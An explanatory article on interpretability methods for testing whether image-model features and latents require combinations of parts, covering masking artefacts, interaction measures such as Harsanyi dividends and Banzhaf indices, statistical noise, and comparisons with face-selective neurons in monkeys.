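Hiding the chosen parts leaves the rest of the photograph visible, including the outline of the head, the ears and the fur. The image with "none" of the parts is then a faceless lion, and the feature may respond to it. If v(∅) is 2.0 and the activation on the full photograph is 3.0, most of the evidence lies outside the chosen parts.

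Adding parts to plain grey removes those other sources of evidence, but it also removes anything else the feature needs. A latent that requires the outline of a head as well as eyes and a nose would stay near zero on every image. If the image with all the parts restores most of the original photograph's activation, the parts are enough, and the smaller subsets are informative. Otherwise, low values for the single parts are not evidence for or against conjunction.

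When the two methods disagree, the researcher can treat the rest of the photograph as another part, which doubles the number of images. The added images show whether a pair of parts activates the feature only in its usual context.

### Filling the gap

A network can respond to whatever covers a missing part of an image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting error missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because the pattern of black squares resembled these objects. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original object. ViT-S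 usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related one.

Missingness bias can also affect vision transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan, then classifies the scan as healthy when black patches cover irrelevant areas but leave the tumour visible. The paper also reports that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing.

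Fill-in that changes a feature's activation is a serious problem for a test of conjunction, because images with fewer parts contain more of it. Suppose a feature is additive, with 1 for the eyes and 1 for the nose, and each grey box covering a missing part lowers its activation by 1, down to a minimum of 0. The image with both parts has no boxes and gives 2. The single-part images have one box each and give 0, as does the image with neither part. The feature looks perfectly conjunctive, and repeating the test on a thousand photographs would give the same wrong answer.

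**Plain colours.** A solid colour reliably removes the original pixels but can create new evidence. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that a network often classified the prairie grouse as the black grouse when black covered part of the image. In a test of "roaring face", a black patch over the mouth could look like a wide-open mouth, so the activation for the eyes and nose alone would include a response to a mouth. Training on images with grey patches makes a network more tolerant of grey, but according to the study, the shape of the mask may still provide evidence. For example, two grey ovals in the right place may look like eyes.

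Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some of the evidence in the image. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the objects in photographs they had blurred completely. In the ResNet, blur reduced the bias compared with plain colours but did not remove it. A blurred nose is still a dark spot below the eyes, so a conjunctive feature may respond to the "eyes only" image and be mistaken for a single-cue feature. Ren and colleagues describe the same error for a bird's head, where blurring the forehead leaves some of its effect in place and the analysis wrongly attributes that effect to the eyes and beak.

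*IBO* (2024), a work on medical images, lists two other simple options. One draws random pixel values from the image's own colours, which preserves its overall statistics but can still leave artefacts. The other estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. For a small gap in smooth skin or fur, this should leave less trace than a single-colour box.

Ren and colleagues compared several ways of filling in masked parts of an image, using 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid, masked random cells, and measured the surviving and new combined effects of cells. They subtracted the level found in pure noise, then divided by the total in the original image to get a score, where lower is better.

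| Fill-in | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average pixel value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Content predicted from the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Values learned for the purpose | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average pixel value is the best simple fill-in for the digits and the worst for the photographs, so a fill-in that works on one kind of image may not work on another. Each set has only 20 images, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

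The learned values did best, but they are a poor choice for testing conjunctions. Ren and colleagues trained them to minimise the effects of small groups of cells, reasoning that the simplest explanation is likely to be right. These values therefore make single parts look as ineffective as possible, which biases the test towards finding conjunctions.

One of their examples shows how the wrong fill-in values can hide a true conjunction. The function is (x − 2)(y − 3), and the image has x = 3 and y = 4. The correct "absent" values are x = 2 and y = 3, which give 0 for neither part, 0 for each alone and 1 for both. If the experimenter uses 1 for both absent values, the same function gives 2 for neither, −2 for x alone, −1 for y alone and 1 for both, and the results no longer look like a conjunction.

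**Generated background.** Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies that use it to remove tumours or replace lesions with healthy tissue. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) gives a reason to prefer it over deleting, blurring or averaging pixels. When researchers use these older methods on the pixels an attribution map marks, to judge the map, real maps often score no better than random ones.

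Inpainting can also restore the part it was meant to remove. Given a lion's face with a gap in the middle, a model is likely to paint a nose there. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that enlarging the mask helps to prevent this, though it also removes more of the surroundings. For a face, the researcher could also prompt the model for plain fur. A person or a separate detector should then confirm that the nose is gone.

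The same problem affects methods that average over everything likely to occupy the gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one such method, Prediction Difference Analysis, which needs a model of what usually appears next to the visible pixels. If 90% of the plausible contents of the gap include a nose, a perfectly conjunctive feature will average 0.9 on the "eyes only" images. That average estimates the feature's response when the nose is hidden, but the test has to measure its response when there is no nose. Predicted content scored well in Ren and colleagues' comparison, but this doesn't show that it would work here, because masking random cells of an image is different from removing a whole part that the rest of the image strongly implies.

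**Dropped tokens.** With a vision transformer, an experimenter can remove a part without painting over it, by deleting the patch tokens that cover it and keeping the others in their positions. Jain and colleagues found less bias with this method than with blacked-out patches. But the transformer with black patches was already much less biased than ResNet-50, so part of the advantage in their main comparison comes from the network itself.

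Dropping tokens still changes the computation, because attention weights sum to one and the remaining tokens therefore receive larger weights. This effect could be large if only a few patches of eyes and nose are left. A latent may also be active on a background patch, as "Despair" was on the floor, and dropping the background would then remove the patch where the experimenter expects to read its activation. Dropping a few tokens from a photograph therefore seems safer than keeping only the parts.

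Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the bias afterwards with MCal, which adjusts a classifier's final scores using a linear formula fitted to pairs of complete and masked images. They report that it often reduces the bias more than retraining or using a version of the transformer that ignores the masked patches. MCal is useful for testing a classifier's answers, but it doesn't change the activations inside the network, so a latent turned off by the black patches would stay off.

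### Controls

The most useful control leaves all the parts visible and covers another area of the image with a box of the same size, shape and fill-in as the one used over the part. In the additive example above, a grey box on the background would lower the activation from 2 to 1, which would show that the box itself suppresses the feature.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* includes this control. Blurring a 3 by 3 block of patches lowered the latents' activation by 1.578 around the peak and by 0.286 at a random location, so the location mattered. The gap was much smaller for one latent that responded to the windows of business jets, where blurring a single patch lowered activation by 0.132 at the peak and by 0.070 at a random location. The random patch may sometimes have covered other windows, so the control area needs checking for copies of the part.

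A control feature can also help check whether the edited image is too unnatural for the test. If the network has a latent that responds to eyes alone, it should stay active on the "eyes only" image. If that latent is inactive too, the image is probably too unnatural, and the inactivity of "roaring face" is weak evidence that it needs a nose. If the latent stays active, a general failure is less likely, although the edit could still affect "roaring face" in particular.

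Replacing the nose with another object, such as a dark button or an ear, shows how specific the requirement is. If the button restores the activation, the feature needs a dark shape below the eyes but not necessarily a nose. The substitute should match the nose in size and contrast, since a pale or tiny one could fail for those reasons rather than because it isn't a nose.

Moving the same eyes and nose to other positions tests whether their arrangement matters as well as their presence. A drop in activation is hard to interpret if the moved parts have visible seams, so the comparison image should have seams too, made by cutting out the parts and pasting them back where they were.

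Repeating the test with a second fill-in shows how much the result depends on the first. Jain and colleagues found that when they changed the colour of the masked regions, the explanations of ResNet-50 agreed little better than random ones. Blur and plain grey make a good pair because blur tends to leave evidence of the masked part, while grey can suppress the evidence that remains. If the feature's activation stays near zero for each single part with both fill-ins, and the grey control box has little effect, a conjunction is a much better explanation than an artefact. Photographs in which a part is naturally missing, such as a face with sunglasses or a dog with its nose behind a ball, provide a further check because they need no editing, although the glasses and the ball may themselves affect the feature.

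## Measuring the interaction between parts

The test images give one activation for each subset of the parts. To measure how far a response depends on the combination, a researcher subtracts what each part contributes alone and looks at what remains. For eyes and a nose, the remainder is

I({eyes, nose}) = v({eyes, nose}) − v({eyes}) − v({nose}) + v(∅)

This quantity is the interaction. All four activations include the baseline v(∅), and the last term makes it cancel. Equivalently, the interaction is how much the nose adds when the eyes are visible minus how much it adds when they are hidden. In the invented "roaring face" example, the nose adds 2.2 with the eyes and 0.1 without them, so the interaction is 2.1.

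A conjunctive feature whose activation rises from 0 to 1 has an interaction of 1, and a disjunctive one has an interaction of −1. Additive and single-cue features both have an interaction of 0, so you need the single-part activations to tell them apart. For the earlier feature with activations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4, the interaction is 0.8, which is 80% of the total rise.

### More than two parts

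With three parts, the calculation also has to separate what all three do together from what each pair does. The usual tool is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1963 to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a set of parts S it is

I(S) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(L)

The sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of parts in S. It adds the activation for L if L leaves out an even number of the parts in S and subtracts it if L leaves out an odd number. For two parts, this is the formula above.

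| Parts | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 − 0 | 0.2 |
| N | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.3 − 0 | 0.3 |
| EN | 2.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 | 2.1 |
| EM | 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 | 0.1 |
| NM | 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0 | 0.1 |
| ENM | 3.0 − 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

The dividends add up to the full response, measured from v(∅). The activation for an incomplete image is likewise v(∅) plus the dividends of all the sets that are completely visible. Hiding the nose removes the four dividends that involve it, 0.1 + 2.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.4, and leaves the 0.6 that the eyes and mouth produce.

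The eyes and nose together account for 70% of this latent's response, and the dividend for all three parts is only 0.1. If the latent responded only to the whole face, that dividend would be close to 3.0 and the others close to zero.

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) cites a proof that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure that reconstructs the output on every incomplete image in this way. This is useful, but it isn't evidence about how a network works, because the arithmetic that turns the eight activations into eight dividends (the one for the empty set is v(∅)) would work on any eight numbers.

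### When either part is enough

Suppose a feature responds to eyes, with an activation of 2 for either eye alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. The interaction between the eyes is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. This negative value corrects for counting the same response twice, so the dividends of 2, 2 and −2 add up to 2, the activation for both eyes together.

A negative interaction can also mean that one part suppresses the response to the other. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, notes that its four-term measure can't distinguish these cases. They can usually be distinguished by looking at the activations. For example, if the two eyes together gave an activation of only 1, less than either eye alone, that would be suppression.

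The sign of a dividend is harder to interpret for larger sets. Suppose any one of three parts is enough to produce the full response of 1. Each single part then has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the set of three has +1, even though the feature doesn't need all three parts. A positive dividend for three or more parts therefore suggests a conjunction only if the smaller sets have small dividends.

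Li and Zhang deal with this by allowing two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction contributes its effect only when every part in the set is visible, as the words "take it easy" do in their example. An OR interaction contributes when at least one part is visible, like "boring" and "disappointing" in a film review. Its formula works backwards from the complete image, with N here meaning the set of all parts:

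I_OR(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(N∖L)

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of visible and masked exchanged. A single OR interaction of 2 describes the two eyes, replacing the dividends 2, 2 and −2. A conjunction is simpler to describe with AND interactions, needing one term instead of the three that OR interactions require.

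To use both kinds at once, the method splits each activation into an AND component and an OR component:

v_AND(T) = v(T)/2 + γ_T,  v_OR(T) = v(T)/2 − γ_T

It then chooses the numbers γ_T that minimize the sum of the interactions' absolute values. For the two eyes, the smallest possible sum is 2, and only the single OR interaction achieves it.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, illustrate the result with a picture of a dog. The nose, tongue and cheek form a dog-snout pattern, an AND interaction that raises the score for "dog". Two spotted regions have an OR interaction, because either is enough to show a speckled coat. They point out that the network need not contain a neuron for the snout. The interaction describes how the network's final score responds to masking, and many units could produce it together.

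The best split isn't always unique. For example, three AND terms describe a feature that needs the nose and at least one eye: +1 for the nose and left eye, +1 for the nose and right eye, and −1 for all three. Three OR terms also describe it: +1 for the nose, +1 for either eye, and −1 for any of the three parts. Both have a total size of 3, and no mixture of AND and OR terms has a smaller one. The method can return either list, but neither is as clear as "nose and at least one eye". For a handful of parts, the table of activations is easier to understand.

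### Whether a few interactions are enough

Ten parts have 1,023 dividends, which would explain very little if most of them were large. Much of the research on these interactions argues that, for any one input, a trained network has only a few that matter. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a version of this claim under three conditions:

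1. Sets with more than some number of parts have no interaction.
2. On average, the output rises as more of the input becomes visible.
3. The output doesn't fall too fast when parts are hidden. If the average rise above the baseline is u with m parts visible, it must be at least (m′/m)^p × u with only m′ visible, for some fixed p.

The proof limits the number of large interactions to roughly a power of the number of parts. Ren, Zhang and colleagues put that power at between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice, while the total number of possible interactions doubles with each added part. If the power is 2, ten parts can have roughly 100 large interactions out of 1,024. The limit is of little use in a test with three parts, because three squared is nine and three parts have only eight subsets.

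The experiments support the claim for whole networks. Ren, Gao and colleagues took ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and tested three language models. On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible interactions exceeded 5% of the largest one. The second condition failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences, depending on the model, and those sentences had more large interactions, averaging 43 to 80. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), Cheng, Cheng and colleagues found an average of 21.8 large AND and OR interactions per handwritten digit and 45.6 per CIFAR-10 photograph. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) relies on the same three conditions and tests the sparsity again on language models.

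But part of this sparsity comes from the measurement. The method chooses the split into AND and OR components that makes the total as small as possible, and *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that the optimised interactions are sparser than plain Harsanyi dividends. Li and Zhang also let the method alter each output by up to 5% of the full response if that shortens the list. Cheng and colleagues allow a similar correction of up to 4%, because they found that small noise in the output can change the interactions considerably. These corrections may be sensible ways to remove noise, but they would also remove real but weak interactions.

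Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge several exceptions, including a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. With ten such patches, each sufficient alone, all 1,023 dividends would be +1 or −1. They argue, reasonably, that such a group can be treated as a single concept, but someone has to recognise the group first.

Critics from outside this line of work object more to the choice of measure than to the claim. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) agree that network outputs depend on a small number of interactions, and use this to analyse inputs with about a thousand parts, but they reject Harsanyi dividends. *Learning to Understand* (2024) had recovered sparse dividends from few samples in simulations, including noisy ones, but Kang and colleagues report that an algorithm of this type fails in practice because the dividends amplify noise. They instead use a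 Fourier transform, which represents the output as a sum of patterns that switch between +1 and −1 as parts appear and disappear. Each coefficient averages over all the masked inputs, so independent errors tend to cancel.

With only two parts, the two approaches lead to the same conclusion, because the Fourier coefficient for the pair is exactly a quarter of the interaction. The objection matters more as the number of parts grows. The general claim remains fairly well supported despite the objection, because a different group also found sparsity using a different measure.

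### From class scores to internal features

Most of these studies set v to a class score, usually the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Cheng and colleagues examine intermediate layers, but they train a linear classifier on all of a layer's features and use its class score. Their results show which combinations of patches a layer can use for classification, but not that any one feature in the layer responds to a combination.

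The same formula works when v is the activation of a single unit or latent, but a result for the class score may not hold for the units inside the network, or vice versa. Suppose a class score is the sum of two features, one that activates only when the eyes and nose are both present and one that activates when at least one of them is. Their interactions are +1 and −1, so the class score has none. It rises by 1 for the eyes and 1 for the nose, as it would if each cue had its own feature. The absence of an interaction in the class score is therefore weak evidence against conjunctive features inside the network.

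The proof of sparsity doesn't cover a perfectly conjunctive feature either. Such a feature stays at its baseline when only one part is visible, so its average rise for one part is zero. The third condition requires that average to be at least a fixed fraction of the rise for two parts, which is impossible if the pair activates the feature. The feature's list of dividends still has just one entry, but this follows from its definition, not from the theorem. Mixed features, such as a latent that is partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive, could have longer lists, and we can't tell from the class-score experiments how often that happens.

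Before testing such features, it helps to run the procedure on a network where the correct result is known. *HarsanyiNet* is convenient because its units are conjunctive by construction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of selected units from earlier layers, multiplies the sum by 0 if any of them is inactive, and applies a ReLU. The paper proves that when v is the unit's own activation, only the complete set of inputs in its receptive field has a non-zero dividend, which equals the activation. A unit with three input regions and an activation of 1.7 should therefore give a dividend of 1.7 for all three together and zero for every smaller set.

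If a non-zero value appears anywhere else, there is a mistake in the masking or the arithmetic. The check only works if the masking matches the network. For images, *HarsanyiNet* treats each location in an early feature map as a part and removes it by setting its features to zero. Painting grey boxes on the photograph is a different operation and could produce other dividends even if the code is correct, so the check can't show that grey boxes are a fair way to remove a nose.

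The network is more than a toy, since it correctly classified 99.2% of handwritten digits and 89.3% of CIFAR-10 images. But testing the procedure on it can only show that the procedure finds conjunctions that exist. A procedure that reported a conjunction for every feature might also pass, so the test also needs a unit that only adds its inputs, where the measured interaction should be zero, and one that takes the larger of two equal inputs, where it should be negative.

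### Before or after the threshold

The measured interaction depends on whether the researcher reads the unit's value before or after the ReLU. For the earlier unit with a bias of −1.5, the interaction before the ReLU is 0.5 − (−0.5) − (−0.5) + (−1.5) = 0, so the unit is additive at that point. After the ReLU, only the image with both parts gives a value above zero, so the interaction is 0.5 and the unit is conjunctive.

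Any nonlinear rescaling can have a similar effect. Suppose the activations are 1, 3, 3 and 9, so adding either part triples the activation. The interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4, but it becomes zero after taking natural logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For an additive feature with activations of 1, 2, 2 and 3, taking logarithms changes the interaction from zero to −0.29, which suggests redundancy.

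Logarithms are a particularly bad fit for latents, which are often exactly zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant first, but the result then depends on the constant. For the eyes and nose in the worked example, with activations of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.4, adding 1 gives an interaction of 0.95 on the logarithmic scale. Adding 0.01 gives 0.04, and adding 0.001 gives −2.13. With the smallest constant, the clearest conjunction in the table looks like a strong redundancy because the logarithm exaggerates the difference between 0 and 0.1.

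Class scores have the same problem. Suppose the log-odds of "face" are −4 with neither part, −2 with either one and 0 with both, so the evidence adds up. The probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which gives an interaction of +0.28. If the rest of the picture already suggests a face, the log-odds might be 0, 2, 2 and 4. The probabilities are then 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28. The eyes and nose contribute the same evidence in both pictures, but measured in probabilities they look like a conjunction in the first and redundant in the second. This is a good reason to use log-odds when studying how parts combine as evidence.

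| Reading | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Activation after the ReLU | Does the signal that later layers receive depend on having both parts? |
| Value before the ReLU | Were the parts already combined before this threshold? |
| Logarithm of the activation | Does each part multiply the response by a fixed factor? |
| Log-odds of a class | How do the parts combine as evidence for the class? |
| Probability of a class | How much does the final confidence depend on having both parts? |

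For a claim such as "this latent needs eyes and a nose", it is natural to measure the interaction in the activation after the ReLU, because people use that value to label and edit latents. The pre-ReLU value is more useful for tracing where the model computes the combination. Researchers should choose the scale before running the test, since otherwise they could try several and report the one with the largest interaction.

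In a perfect conjunction, the three incomplete images give exactly the same activation and the complete one gives more, so the interaction is positive on any scale that preserves the order of the values. The choice of scale is most likely to change the conclusion for intermediate features, which respond substantially to single parts.

### Noise and the number of images

Every activation in the formula has some error. The network is normally deterministic, but its activations vary slightly with the fill-in, the outline of each part and the exact crop. A dividend for a set of |S| parts combines 2^|S| activations. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the dividend is 2^|S| times that of a single activation. If each activation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the dividend's standard deviation is 0.2 for two parts, 0.28 for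 three and 3.2 for ten.

In the worked example, the dividend of 2.1 for the eyes and nose would be far outside this noise, while the 0.1 for the complete set would be well within it. If a study averages the strength of interactions and ignores their signs, random errors alone make large sets appear to have strong interactions. Averaging the signed values avoids this bias.

Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern when they added slight random noise to the images. The ratio of each interaction's average to its standard deviation fell as the number of parts grew. Conclusions about pairs should therefore be easier to reproduce than those about sets of five or six parts.

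Using more source images gives a more precise estimate of each dividend. A researcher calculates the dividend separately for every image, then finds the average and its confidence interval. Suppose that 50 unrelated images give an average dividend of 2.1 for the eyes and nose, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The 95% interval runs from about 1.85 to 2.35. If the dividend for the eyes, nose and mouth averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, its interval runs from −0.23 to 0.43. These results show a clear interaction between the eyes and nose, but they don't show whether the mouth adds anything to that combination.

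The sample size here is the number of images. Eight masked versions of one lion image count as one image, and twenty frames of the same lion provide little more information than one. A confidence interval that treats all the masked versions as independent would be much too narrow.

### Estimates for many parts

Testing every subset of 20 parts takes more than a million runs for each source image. If only pairs matter, 211 runs are enough to test the empty image, each part alone and each pair. But this measures each pair with all the other parts hidden, and the result can change when more of the image is visible.

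Interaction indices average over these contexts. For parts i and j, the interaction in the presence of a set S of other parts is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages Δᵢⱼ(S) over random sets S, with every size equally likely and every set of a given size equally likely. The Banzhaf index also takes an average, but includes each other part in S independently with probability 1/2, so most contexts contain about half of the other parts. A weighted Banzhaf index includes each part with probability p instead.

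In the worked example, the interaction between the eyes and nose is 2.1 without the mouth and 2.2 with it, so both the Shapley and the ordinary Banzhaf index are 2.15. Averaging loses more information when the interaction varies more between contexts. If a feature needs the nose and at least one eye, the interaction between the nose and the left eye is 1 when the right eye is hidden and 0 when it is visible. The weighted index is therefore 1 − p, where p is the probability that the right eye is visible. This gives 0.7 for p = 0.3 and 0.3 for p = 0.7, but neither average shows that the interaction is present only when the right eye is hidden.

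Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues apply weighted Banzhaf interactions to CLIP and its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP-2 in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025). The parts are image patches and words, and v is the model's similarity score for the image and caption. Their method, FIxLIP, masks random sets of patches and words, then finds the single and pairwise effects that best predict the resulting scores. A high value of p keeps most of the input visible, which makes the masked images more like ordinary photographs.

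The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the input. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 words together produce 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs the method can keep only the patches and words with the highest individual scores. Keeping 72 leaves 2,556 pairs. The method also saves time by encoding images and captions separately, so 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions can be combined into about two million scores.

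One test joined four pictures of different objects into one image and checked whether each word in the caption interacted with the right picture. When the caption named all four objects, FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the version, compared with 0.37 for ordinary Shapley values and 0.25 for random scores. This shows that pairwise measures can recover relations that a single attribution map can't. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because a method that doesn't score pairs can't link a word to a particular picture. In another example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the word "dollar", which suggests that the model matched the spelling.

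*MultiSHAP* (2025) uses the Shapley interaction index for pairs of patches and words. Its formula includes an extra factor of one half, so its values aren't directly comparable with the standard index. As in FIxLIP, the method uses the whole model's output in place of v and measures only pairs. Pairwise values may not show that a feature requires three parts. For example, the Shapley index is 0.5 for every pair both when a feature gives 1 only if all three parts are visible and when a feature adds 0.5 for each visible pair.

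Either index could use a latent's activation instead, but FIxLIP would lose its main efficiency gain. An image latent doesn't depend on the caption, so 2,048 masked images would give 2,048 readings rather than two million. For a single latent with a few candidate parts, testing every subset of parts usually takes less computation. It also gives exact dividends for each image without an index.

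## What face-selective neurons teach about the test

Neuroscientists were asking whether single brain cells need several parts of an object at once to respond long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. They recorded from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex and neighbouring areas, where some cells fire strongly when the animal sees a face and weakly when it sees most other things. Such a cell looks like a detector for whole faces, and checking this takes the same images as checking a latent. Here v(S) is the cell's firing rate when the monkey sees only the parts in S.

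These recordings matter here because many cells that seemed to need a whole face turned out to follow another rule, and because the experiments revealed several ways a test can go wrong, which apply equally to networks. We can't infer from the recordings how a network's features behave, since cells and units combined objects differently in the comparison with AlexNet described earlier.

### Cells that need a whole body

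Wachsmuth, Oram and Perrett (1994), in *Recognition of Objects and Their Component Parts*, screened 7,287 cells in five monkeys and found 64 that responded more to a whole human body than to other objects. They tested 53 of these with the whole body, the head alone and the body without its head, usually hiding the unwanted part with black tape on a photographic slide.

| Parts that activated the cell when shown alone | Cells | Share |
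|---|---|---|
| Head only | 17 | 32% |
| Rest of the body only | 5 | 9% |
| Both, each by itself | 22 | 42% |
| Neither | 9 | 17% |

The nine cells in the last row look conjunctive, since they responded only to the whole body. They make up 17% of the 53 cells, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The count could also be wrong because the test can miss weak responses. A cell counted as unresponsive if its firing did not differ significantly from its firing to control objects or to no image, sometimes with only five presentations of each image. Suppose a cell fires three extra spikes per second for the head, three for the body and six for both. In noisy data, only the response to both might be significant, so an additive cell would look conjunctive. A better test measures the interaction directly and gives its confidence interval.

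The table can also miss combinations. Of the 22 cells that responded to just one part, ten responded differently when the other part was also visible. A part that has no effect alone may therefore still matter, which is a good reason to keep it in the test of a latent.

*Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* (2025) made a similar comparison using images of monkeys, with the isolated head and body in the same positions as in the whole monkey. The typical response to the whole monkey was smaller than the sum of the responses to its parts. Some cells responded to the head or the headless body but not to the whole monkey, the opposite of how a conjunctive cell would respond.

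### Taking a cartoon face apart

Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, tested every subset of the seven parts of a cartoon face (hair, outline, eyes, irises, eyebrows, nose and mouth). They recorded from the middle face patch, a small area they had located with brain scans, where 94% of 286 cells were face-selective. Removing parts from a cartoon leaves no cut edges, so nothing had to be filled in to make the 128 images. In a separate check on 66 cells, complete cartoon faces produced 83% of the response to photographs of faces.

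The firing of each of the 33 cells tested this way depended on between one and four parts. Freiwald and colleagues then used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to divide the variation in each cell's responses into effects of single parts, pairs and larger sets. Single parts explained 52% of the variance on average, and pairs another 18%. Most cells (78%) had significant pairwise interactions, but none had more than five of the 21 possible. Freiwald and colleagues concluded that the cells were neither simple feature detectors nor highly nonlinear detectors of the whole face.

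The second conclusion is sound for whole faces, but the percentages don't exclude a conjunction of two parts. Consider a feature that gives 1 when the eyes and nose are both present and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.5 across all the images with eyes and 0 across those without, so ANOVA credits the eyes with a large effect of their own. If every subset appears equally often, the expected shares are:

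| Feature | Single parts | Pairs | Larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Needs two parts | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Needs three parts | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Needs all seven parts | 5.5% | 16.5% | 78% |

In the recorded cells, the remaining 30% includes any noise as well as larger interactions, so the ratio of the pairs' share to the single parts' share is a fairer comparison than the shares themselves. That ratio is about 0.35 for the cells, and it would be 0 for an additive feature, 0.5 for one that requires two parts and 3 for one that requires all seven. However, a disjunctive feature has the same shares as a conjunctive one over the same parts, so telling them apart requires the direction of the interaction as well as the ANOVA percentages.

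The evidence was mostly against conjunction. The response to the complete cartoon face was on average only 42% of the summed responses to its seven parts, whereas a conjunctive cell would respond well above the sum. Many cells also fired at their maximum rate to both the complete face and several incomplete ones, so the missing parts can't have been necessary for that response.

The comparison with the sum depends on the baseline, however. In the check on 66 cells, isolated cartoon parts produced 24% of the response to a real face, and non-face objects produced 17%. Seven parts at 24% each add up to 168%, about twice the 83% for the complete cartoon. But if any object produces 17%, subtracting that baseline leaves 7% for each part, or 49% in total, and 66% for the complete cartoon, which is then greater than the sum of its parts. This is a rough calculation from averages over different images,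 and it doesn't affect the finding about incomplete faces. But it's a good reason to test a latent on an unrelated object of similar size as well as on a blank image.

The same cells also depended on the rest of the face in a way that the 128 images could not reveal. Freiwald and colleagues varied the shape of one feature, such as the distance between the eyes, first within a complete face and then with the other parts removed. Of 49 cells, 14 lost their sensitivity to the feature when the rest of the face was removed. The other 35 were on average 2.2 times as sensitive when the rest of the face was present. A cell that fires when shown only the eyes can therefore still need other parts of the face to be sensitive to the eyes' shape. A test that only shows and hides parts measures the effect of their presence, so its result does not support a claim about their shape.

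Freiwald and colleagues also use the word "conjunctive" differently. They apply it to a cell's representation when the cell is sensitive to several dimensions of a face, such as its width and the size of its irises. The typical cell was sensitive to about three dimensions, but a cell can be sensitive to three without requiring all three. Adding the separate sensitivities predicted responses to pairs of dimensions almost as well as multiplying them did, with a correlation of 0.88 for the sum and 0.89 for the product.

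### One eye and an outline

The posterior face patch comes earlier in the visual pathway than the middle one, and cells there can respond to even less of a face. Issa and DiCarlo (2012), in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, showed a photograph of a monkey's face through a small window that changed position every 47 milliseconds, and compared the cells' firing with the window's position. They also pasted the eyes, nose and mouth in different combinations into a face outline filled with noise.

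Nearly all the face-selective cells responded to a single eye within the outline. They responded almost as strongly to an image with only that eye as to the complete face, even when the eye was in the wrong place. Issa and DiCarlo concluded that the early response combines local features roughly by adding them. If so, a cell can respond far more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes without needing two eyes, a nose and a mouth.

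These experiments have two limitations. All the follow-up tests used the same monkey face, and another face might have given different weights to the parts. Many of the recordings also combined the spikes of several neighbouring cells. If one cell needs both the eye and the outline and its neighbour responds to either one alone, their summed firing can look additive, just as two opposite interactions can cancel in a class score. Issa and DiCarlo isolated single cells for some of their analyses, so this is less of a concern.

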